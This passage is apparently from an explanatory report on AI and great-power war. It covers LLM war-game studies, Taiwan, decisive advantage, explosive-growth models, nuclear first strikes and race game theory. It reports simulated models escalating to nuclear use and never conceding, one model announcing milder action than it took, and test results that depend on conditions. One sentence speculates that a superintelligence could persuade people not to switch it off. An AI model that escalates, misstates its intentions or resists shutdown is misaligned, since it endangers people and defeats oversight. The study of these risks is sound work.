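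GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was. Eight of the options involved concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

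Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with. The rules may be an even bigger limitation, because they often rewarded escalation, which a real crisis might not. A side gained territory by taking more violent action than its opponent, and won if it gained enough.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer some evidence that a game's design affects whether AI players escalate. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, gave AI players a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.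 League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they don't know what explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out.

Their explanation is less comforting than it seems, because a government that asks an AI system for advice in a crisis will usually state its goals, much as the researchers did in their third version.

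Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Scholars have written far more about nuclear threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about human leaders. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and examines whether the cultural associations of other languages could make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to proliferation and arms control.

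A more basic objection is that no leader will let a machine decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers found none for nuclear decision-making. American and Chinese leaders have agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power will do so. The Soviet Union built a system called “dead hand” to automate part of the launch decision, and a weaker state that feared losing its forces might want something similar.

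The objection is strong against the idea of a chatbot launching missiles, but Payne doesn't expect that either. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that “no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos”, but that AI already helps shape the discussions of human strategists. Conventional war is also much more automated. AI helped American and Israeli forces select and track targets in their 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. A similar campaign against China or Russia could destroy radars or command posts that also serve nuclear forces, and human leaders would then have to decide whether a nuclear attack was coming.

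### Local wars that spread

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a local crisis to become a war between the United States and China. China claims the island, and the United States sells it weapons without promising to defend it. AI has given both countries more to gain or lose there. Brundage notes that American companies such as Nvidia make most advanced AI hardware in partnership with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands.

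If China blockaded Taiwan mainly to force it into political talks, the blockade would also cut American AI companies off from many of their chips. Washington might mistake this for an attempt to win the AI race, which would give it more reason to break the blockade. China might then misread the American response. If the fighting reached American bases in Japan, Japan would probably join in.

The plants also give both sides a reason to be careful, because a war would probably wreck them. That reason will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. Brundage thinks China's share of world chip production may grow, and warns that separate supply chains could leave the two countries with less incentive to negotiate. But China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and chips alone are unlikely to determine whether there is a war.

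Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have neglected wars that do not begin between great powers, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. Their examples of flashpoints include the South China Sea; Sudan, where six outside states are involved; and the India–Pakistan rivalry, in which they say great powers now back opposite sides for the first time.

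They model the direct route to great-power war by multiplying four things: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers take opposite sides, how often those cases escalate, and how often efforts to stop the escalation fail. An example with made-up figures shows how much the last factor matters. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year (the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 involving states for 2024), great powers take opposite sides in 5% of them, and a tenth of those cases escalate. That makes 0.3 dangerous confrontations a year. If diplomacy stops 99% of these, the risk of a great-power war is 0.3% a year, or about 9% over 30 years. If diplomacy stops only 97%, the 30-year risk is about 24%.

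No proxy war during the Cold War became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to leaders managing the conflicts carefully, though sometimes they barely succeeded. Leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and could distance themselves from what the forces they backed did. Autonomous weapons could give leaders less time and make it harder to deny involvement, while fake images and recordings could make it harder to trust what the other side said. Local wars also let armies try out AI weapons and share what they learn, which could speed up the arms race between the powers that back them.

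The paper makes a reasonable case that these dangers deserve study, but it judges only the direction of each effect, not its size, and it assumes that capable AI reaches smaller states and armed groups. The researchers also think such conflicts would probably increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism. They are least sure about a third danger, that desperate forces would deploy AI systems that nobody could reliably control.

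### Weaker trade ties

War does more economic damage when the countries fighting trade with each other. If robots and cheap solar power let each country make what it now imports, as they do in the *Taxonomy*, a war would disrupt less of its economy. Drones could also replace soldiers, so a government would have fewer deaths to explain to its voters.

In the example of the territory worth 100, this makes overconfidence more dangerous. With war costs of 10 on each side, the governments could reach a deal as long as their estimates of victory added up to no more than 120%. If automation reduces the cost to 4 each, the limit falls to 108%. A total between those limits could then lead to war, whereas the potential loss of trade previously left room for a deal.

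The evidence that trade prevents war is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, two American political scientists, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1985 and found fewer military disputes between those whose economies depended more on trade with each other. Katherine Barbieri studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and found that very close economic ties made disputes more likely. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments that expect to fight each other may avoid trading. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, so trade can't prevent every war between great powers, though it may prevent some.

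To reconcile such findings, Dale Copeland has suggested that governments care about the trade they expect in future. Dependence encourages peace when they expect trade to continue, but gives them a reason to fight when they expect to lose it. Japan depended heavily on American oil and attacked the United States in December 1941, months after Washington cut off the supply. American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China could create a milder version of this danger, since China's economy can run without the best chips, while Japan's navy needed oil. The two cases would be more alike if leaders came to believe that chips would decide which country survived as a great power.

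On Copeland's account, self-sufficiency could make war less likely, since a country that needs no imports need not fear losing them. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that AI-driven growth might largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. The most dangerous period may therefore be the transition, when countries still depend on one another for chips and energy but expect to be cut off. But abundance wouldn't settle disputes over territory that people value for its history, as many Chinese nationalists value Taiwan.

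### Could AI help prevent such wars?

If wars come from error, better information should prevent some of them. Kreps imagines governments using AGI to forecast how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them, how a blockade would affect politics in the blockaded country, or how a proxy war might escalate. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and report results. Two rivals that distrusted each other's aims might then still agree on what would probably happen if one of them mobilized its army. AI could also help monitor arms control agreements, and Rendall and colleagues think it might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions in a crisis.

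A neutral AI system could also mediate between two governments by taking confidential information from both and looking for a settlement that each preferred to war, without revealing either side's limits to the other. If each government expected to win, the system might persuade them that they could not both be right. But both would have to trust it with secrets that a rival would try hard to steal, and each would be tempted to lie to it.

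Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it shares information while its rival keeps secrets. Kreps also acknowledges that a shared forecasting system could spread the same mistake to every government using it, and that a small error early in a chain of reasoning could grow into bad advice.

The simulated crises give a little evidence about how well AI models forecast. Payne found that the models usually predicted their opponents' actions fairly well but sometimes failed badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took, and predicted a large conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead. If a system is accurate in ordinary times, a government could trust it just when it is about to fail.

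Accurate predictions did not always keep the peace either. In the games without deadlines, opponents correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, and they escalated because they thought it was safe. A forecasting tool can help a government avoid a war it doesn't want, but it can also show how far the government can push a cautious rival.

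## Could the leading state overpower its nuclear-armed rivals?

A state far enough ahead in AI might no longer fear the retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from fighting each other. Nick Bostrom discussed such a lead, called a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his description of it as sufficient for "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, which also requires the leader to be able to keep its position indefinitely.

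Nine states have nuclear weapons and more than 180 don't. If the leading state had a vastly better army, it could overpower most of the states without nuclear weapons, unless an ally was willing to risk nuclear war to defend them. A rival that could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons would be much harder to overpower.

### How a small lead could grow

Bostrom argues that once AI systems do most AI research, a project that is slightly ahead will widen its lead, because its systems are the best researchers and so it improves faster than its rivals. IAPS adds that the leader could use its better AI to interfere with rival programmes while it built up its industry and then its armed forces. The leader's advantage depends on the size of the gap in capability, so a country that reached superintelligence a week early would gain little if its rival's systems remained nearly as good.

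In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group debated Bostrom's chapter. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast progress could give one actor a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that the Spaniards brought diseases to which they were immune, and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. The comparison has some value because a state with advanced AI might also find allies inside a rival country, but neither empire had a weapon that could reach Spain.

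In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could give the leading state an overwhelming military advantage. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's army was no larger than Iraq's, but it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

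Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition still left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. At that rate, six of 600 nuclear warheads would get through.

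His technical forecasts have held up better since 2024 than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his dated predictions, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He expected governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, but commercial deals and looser export controls have run against that expectation. His record on computing power gives some reason to take his timelines seriously, but it isn't evidence that drones could disable a fleet of submarines.

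### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In his piece for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers how a country could dominate the world without fighting. If its economy grew much faster than all the others, the leading country could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share today, so its economy is a third the size of all the others combined. It grows 30% a year, and the rest grow 3%. Its share s after t years follows from

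s / (1 − s) = (1/3) × (1.30 / 1.03)^t.

The leader would take about 14 years to reach a 90% share, which would make its economy nine times as large as the others combined, and about 24 years to reach a 99% share. The table adds two cases in which the leader grows faster while the rest still grow at 3% a year.

| Leader's growth | Share after six months | Share after two years | Time to reach 90% | Time to reach 99% |
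|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 27% | 35% | 14 years | 24 years |
| Doubles every year | 32% | 56% | 5 years | 9 years |
| Doubles every month | 95% | Over 99.9% | 5 months | 8 months |

If the rest caught up after six months and then grew just as fast, the leader's share would stay at the level in the second column. A six-month lead would therefore give a country little advantage if its output doubled every year, but an overwhelming one if it doubled every month.

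Even the slowest of these rates would be extraordinary for a large economy. China's long boom averaged about 10% a year. Davidson (2021), in Open Philanthropy's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considered whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. The report calls such growth "wholly unprecedented" and concludes that it is plausible but far from certain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighs nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It also finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but considers high confidence unwarranted. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth very much.

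Physical resources seriously constrain economic growth. To double its output every month, a country would have to double its mines, power stations and factories almost as fast, or get far more out of each one.

Davidson thinks that growth could nevertheless keep accelerating. A rich country today can't quickly turn its output into more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output to invest. His simplified model uses the equation

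Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. With k set at 0.1, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 20% a year and an economy of size 1 at 10%. After four years the larger one has reached 10 and the smaller one about 1.7, so a two-to-one lead has become six-to-one. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in the fifth year, so growth must depart from it before then.

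Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so a country with 25% of world output could not isolate itself and outgrow a bloc with the other 75%. It would need more than half of world output to do that. Davidson thinks AI could give the United States such a share, since Britain's rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

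No country makes advanced chips by itself, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a break in trade in which every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its former level. The leader would keep its share of world output and might recover within weeks if growth were fast enough. But a leader that depended on foreign chipmaking machines might suffer more than countries that mostly exported food or metals.

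Another problem for a bloc is that its members could later exclude each other, as they had excluded outsiders. If 51 of 100 equal partners could exclude the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could exclude the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Even a huge lead might not last, because growth would slow as the leader approached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Its rivals would have good reason to object before that happened.

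### How quickly leads disappear

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. A leader has to make discoveries, while countries behind it can copy them. Japan and China both grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that others had developed.

AI can spread much faster than industrial technology did. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that "reasons" at length before it answers, and published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek copied training techniques from American companies and improved on them.

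If the leader's economy doubled every year, a four-month lead would raise its share of world output from 25% to about 29%. If it doubled every month, the same lead would raise its share to about 84%. One model's release is a limited guide to how long a lead would last, because a company can copy a training method more easily than it can build the data centres to use the resulting model on a large scale.

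The leader would also have to stop its own companies from spreading the technology. Davidson expects American AI firms to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American system might show a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Foreign engineers could also take apart any chip or robot they could buy. Blocking all this would require an enormous government effort that would cost American firms revenue and conflict with American ideas about freedom and fair dealing. Davidson thinks such a block would most likely come from an alliance restricting exports to authoritarian countries. Washington's looser export controls make even that seem less likely for now.

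Spies could also shorten a lead. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project helped Moscow test an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American AI laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AGI. He recognizes that this complicates his military argument, because a lead of a few months can be decisive only if the leader can keep its secrets for that long.

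A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the leading state will find it easier to keep its secrets. Once AI systems do all the research, no human researchers will know the secrets, so rivals will have nobody to bribe or recruit. The commenter also expects the leader's better AI to make its computers much harder to hack. But AI might not take over all the research until late in an intelligence explosion. Before then, people would still know how the systems worked, and a rival could steal one and start its own intelligence explosion.

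The size of the current American lead depends on what one measures. Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that the United States has several advantages in AI development, which might compound. IAPS thinks a shortage of computing power could keep China behind even if it had the same models. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could make up for weaker chips by building faster, since in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought China's models were then comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, but R1 soon made that estimate obsolete.

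The size of the American lead also depends on China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and IAPS reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to it. The American lead could shrink if these skeptics changed their minds. If they are wrong and keep their view, the lead could grow before Beijing notices.

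### Would wealth bring command?

James Fearon argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even if the leading state reached 99% of world output, it couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its greater wealth and larger arsenal, the United States has not even persuaded the Kim family to stop building more nuclear weapons.

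Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep raising that risk even after losing on the battlefield, and it may accept more risk than its rival because it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

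Nuclear weapons are much less useful against a rival that only gets richer. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly to make another country share its medicines or buy its exports. If the leading state in Davidson's scenario never invaded another country, its rivals might never have good reason to retaliate. They would remain sovereign, with their territory and governments intact, but would lose most of their influence over world affairs. Leaders used to governing a great power might take little comfort in keeping their sovereignty.

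### Why a disarming first strike is so difficult

To escape retaliation altogether, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming first strike would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that this would involve thousands of uncertain steps. Sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned, and the attacker could never test the whole operation in realistic conditions. If the strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. Even at 99.99% reliability per step, the strike would still fail about one time in ten.

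An attacker could improve these odds by assigning several weapons to each target. That wouldn't help if all the weapons relied on the same mistaken assumption about, say, what a submarine sounds like. Superintelligence could run more and better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were right. A leader would therefore have to risk losing several cities based on a probability that nobody had been able to check.

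The defender can make the attacker's task harder. Decoys give the attacker more objects to identify. A commander can choose a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, and an AI with no information about the toss can't predict the result. Keeping a computer disconnected from outside networks (an "air gap") makes it harder to hack. Senders and receivers can protect unavoidable radio messages with printed tables of random codes.

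Air gaps sometimes fail, as when the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection. But Fearon notes that disabling a rival's nuclear command systems would probably only delay retaliation. The warheads would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before technicians restored control.

Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* goes further, arguing, according to Fearon, that AI can't solve the sensor fusion problem that a disarming strike would pose. Sensor fusion means combining readings from satellites, radar, sonar and other instruments into one picture of where everything is. The software has to decide which readings come from the same object. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, and with 20 objects there are more than two quintillion.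 Good software needn't try every pairing, but the task becomes far harder with more sensors, missing readings and decoys. Geist thinks the problem may be computationally intractable even for quantum computers.

Computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly, so Geist's argument doesn't rule out great progress in tracking submarines. But an approximate answer is much less useful here than in most applications, because an attacker who finds 95% of a rival's 600 warheads has missed 30. IAPS also thinks an attempt to sabotage a whole arsenal, perhaps with tiny drones, could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

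### Why missile defence doesn't settle the matter

The leading state wouldn't need a perfect first strike if it could intercept its rival's surviving warheads. Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. If the leading state's AI might hijack a missile's communications, the rival can program the missile before launch and never contact it again.

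States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into a rival's cities, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

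These countermeasures protect deterrence but also create risks. A missile that nobody can call back is dangerous if someone launches it by mistake, and the discovery of a foreign bomb in a harbour could start a war. Fearon admits that restoring second-strike capability could bring such dangers and be very expensive.

His argument also assumes that threatened states have time to respond. Dispersing mobile launchers or keeping bombers in the air takes days, but building new submarines and torpedoes takes years. If a large AI lead opened up within months, a rival might have to rely on the forces it already had. But the attacker would also need time to build factories and sensors and train crews before it could use its new ideas.

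### Could superintelligence find another way?

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. People trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete, but it doesn't show that an undiscovered method exists. Fearon doubts that this kind of argument can guide policy. He compares such debates to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI might have any power that physics allows, the only rational response would be to destroy every advanced AI project at once, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Even a superintelligence couldn't travel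 faster than light, recover information that no sensor had recorded, or build an army without many people and organizations changing what they do. Robots might weaken the last of these limits, but only after someone had built them.

An AI system might also blackmail the officers who control a rival's missiles, or manipulate its president into giving way. Fearon says he isn't sure what could be done about this, and he repeatedly makes an exception for "mind control" when he dismisses other threats. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could persuade people not to switch it off. Persuading a missile crew to ignore an order might be harder, especially if the crew had been warned. Still, subversion would avoid most of the engineering problems that make a first strike hard, and it deserves more attention than further debate about submarines.

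A temporary advantage might also be enough if the leader used it to become permanently dominant. It could disarm its rivals, or claim resources in space that they could never win back. But a shorter period of advantage would leave the leader less time to build the necessary hardware and make it rely more on untested plans. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in forthcoming work, considers a decisive advantage unlikely because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once to reduce the harm from retaliation below disastrous levels.

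Even a leading state that could win might not want to fight. IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a country get its way with almost no harm to itself. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might prefer trade and rapid growth to a confrontation that put its cities at risk. China's leaders couldn't be sure of that, and fear could lead them to attack the American AI programme.

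### The threats that worry Fearon more

Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well could overwhelm a state without nuclear weapons, or take marginal territory from one that has them. China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications might also gain a large advantage, at least for a while. He guesses that AI would favour defenders in the long run, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better surveillance would expose them.

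He also concedes that a small improvement in first-strike capability could make a crisis more dangerous. He thinks a calculated surprise attack is unlikely, but two frightened governments might each worry that the other was about to strike. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security.

Fearon is more concerned about what advanced AI would let individuals and small groups do. If it let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, at least one of the world's eight billion people would try. States are somewhat easier to deter from using such weapons because they fear retaliation and have to protect their own populations. He also expects AI to make propaganda more effective, though probably by spreading distrust and division rather than winning everyone over to one view. A divided society would find it harder to deal with the other dangers,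 and foreign governments would have little reason to stop encouraging the division.

The United States and China could have a common interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon expects cooperation on pathogens to be much harder, because wide access to biological research probably has enormous benefits and inspectors would struggle to tell vaccine research from weapons research.

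## Can rival states agree to limit or share advanced AI?

Two governments may both prefer a slower, safer approach to AI and still race each other. In a simple game that illustrates this, each government chooses whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, they develop AI carefully and share its benefits, and each gets 5 points. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the 10. If either government races, there is also a probability q of disaster, perhaps because the winner loses control of its AI. In a disaster, neither government gets any points and each loses 20.

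Suppose q is 10%. A government that races alone can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, more than the 5 it would get from joint restraint. If its rival races, holding back gives it −2 and racing gives it 2.5. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each can expect 2.5, half of what joint restraint would have given them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

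The game changes if the danger is greater. Once q exceeds 1/6, or about 17%, a lone racer can expect less (10 − 30q) than the 5 it would get by holding back. A government that expects its rival to hold back should then hold back too. But one that expects its rival to race should still race, because it faces the disaster either way and racing gives it a chance at the prize. Game theorists call this problem of trust a stag hunt, after two hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

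The table shows what one government can expect in each case. The last column shows how confident that government must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own better choice.

| Risk of disaster | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 | Racing always pays more |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
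| 30% | 5 | 1 | −6 | −2.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 5 | −5 | −10 | −7.5 | 20% |

More rivals make trust harder. If a government had four rivals and thought each was 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four would is only 66%. If any one of them could spoil the agreement, that isn't enough for the government to hold back too when the risk of disaster is 20%.

The threshold also depends on how bad governments think a disaster would be. If they counted it as a loss of 200 instead of 20, restraint would become stable at a risk of about 2.4%.

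### What the published models add

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar game. Two countries are working on AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, less than half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

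Accelerating against a cautious rival increases a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. If the winner shared enough to raise B to 6, the gain would fall to 1.2. Sharing with the loser can therefore help prevent a race, provided each country believes beforehand that the other would share if it won.

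In another version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress while they wait. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. When AGI is probably many rounds away, joint caution can last as long as it benefits them more in the meantime than joint acceleration would. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more, so an agreement may be easiest to reach early on, when governments feel the least need for one. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

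Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they assume AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries have the same things to gain and lose, and that both see the dangers in the same way. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In the game at the start of this section, a government that thought the risk was 5% would race. A rival that thought it was 30% would expect this and race too, although it would have kept an agreement with a government that shared its estimate.

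Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of “wonder weapons” or a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. So does playing the game repeatedly, although repetition can help in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. Repetition usually supports cooperation because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow, but a breakthrough that left the victim too weak to retaliate would remove that deterrent. In Root's model, shared dangers can make cooperation possible, but only if governments believe the dangers are real.

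*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the danger is already great enough to make the race a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back if the others do too. In its model, countries that hold back neither gain nor lose. If losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the risk of losing control exceeds 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, have put the risk at 10% or more, but presidents may not share their estimates. A commenter adds that a leader who hoped superintelligence would stop ageing might value a quick victory much more than the model assumes.

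An agreement is also more stable when each side gains more from keeping it. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 20, an agreement that stopped AI development and gave each side nothing would be stable only if the risk exceeded 33%. If the agreement gave each side 5, it would be stable at any risk above 17%. Countries should therefore find it easier to share AI's benefits than to give them up, if they can agree on how to divide them.

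### Agreements that cost little sovereignty

The least demanding agreement is a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. An AI hotline could let a government warn its rival that it had lost control of a system, or explain that it hadn't ordered a cyberattack. This might prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop an AI race, because a hotline requires no inspections and leaves each government free to do as it likes.

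A shared incident centre would require a little more of governments, which would have to report their failures. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, members of a panel on the subject considered such a centre a priority. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo called for investment in testing and for standards that work across countries. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, stressed the need for agencies that can enforce rules.

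Governments could also do safety research together. If they were going to race anyway, halving the risk from 20% to 10% would raise each one's expected payoff from 0 to 2.5. But if they were already holding back at 20%, the lower risk could tempt both to race, which would reduce each one's expected payoff from 5 to 2.5. This is a reason for combining research with limits on AI rather than leaving the risk high. Research might also show that the danger is greater than governments had thought.

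GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes the launch in Geneva of a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The compact's supporters want countries to agree before a major crisis forces them to, and look to the Red Cross, arms control and the landmine ban as examples. The landmine ban shows that a treaty can change what many countries do, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have left since Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI treaty would be much less useful without the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI.

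### The “dead zone” and the AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why AI is hard to control by treaty. If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely. If the technology is also part of everything else a country does, examining it closely reveals many other secrets. AI has both problems, which puts it in what they call the “dead zone” for arms control, where an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more than a government could safely reveal.

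They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about the country's conventional forces. But checking what an advanced AI model is for could require access to its algorithms, training data and plans for its use. A rival could use that knowledge to copy the model or find weaknesses in weapons that depend on it.

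AI may also move other weapons into the dead zone. Warships without crews don't need cabins or life-support systems, so they can look much like automated cargo ships. A navy could also fit missile launchers to a cargo ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armed forces quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten some conversions from months to hours.

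But governments can sometimes make military technology easier to recognize. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Observers could then tell them apart, although neither government had made the change for that reason.

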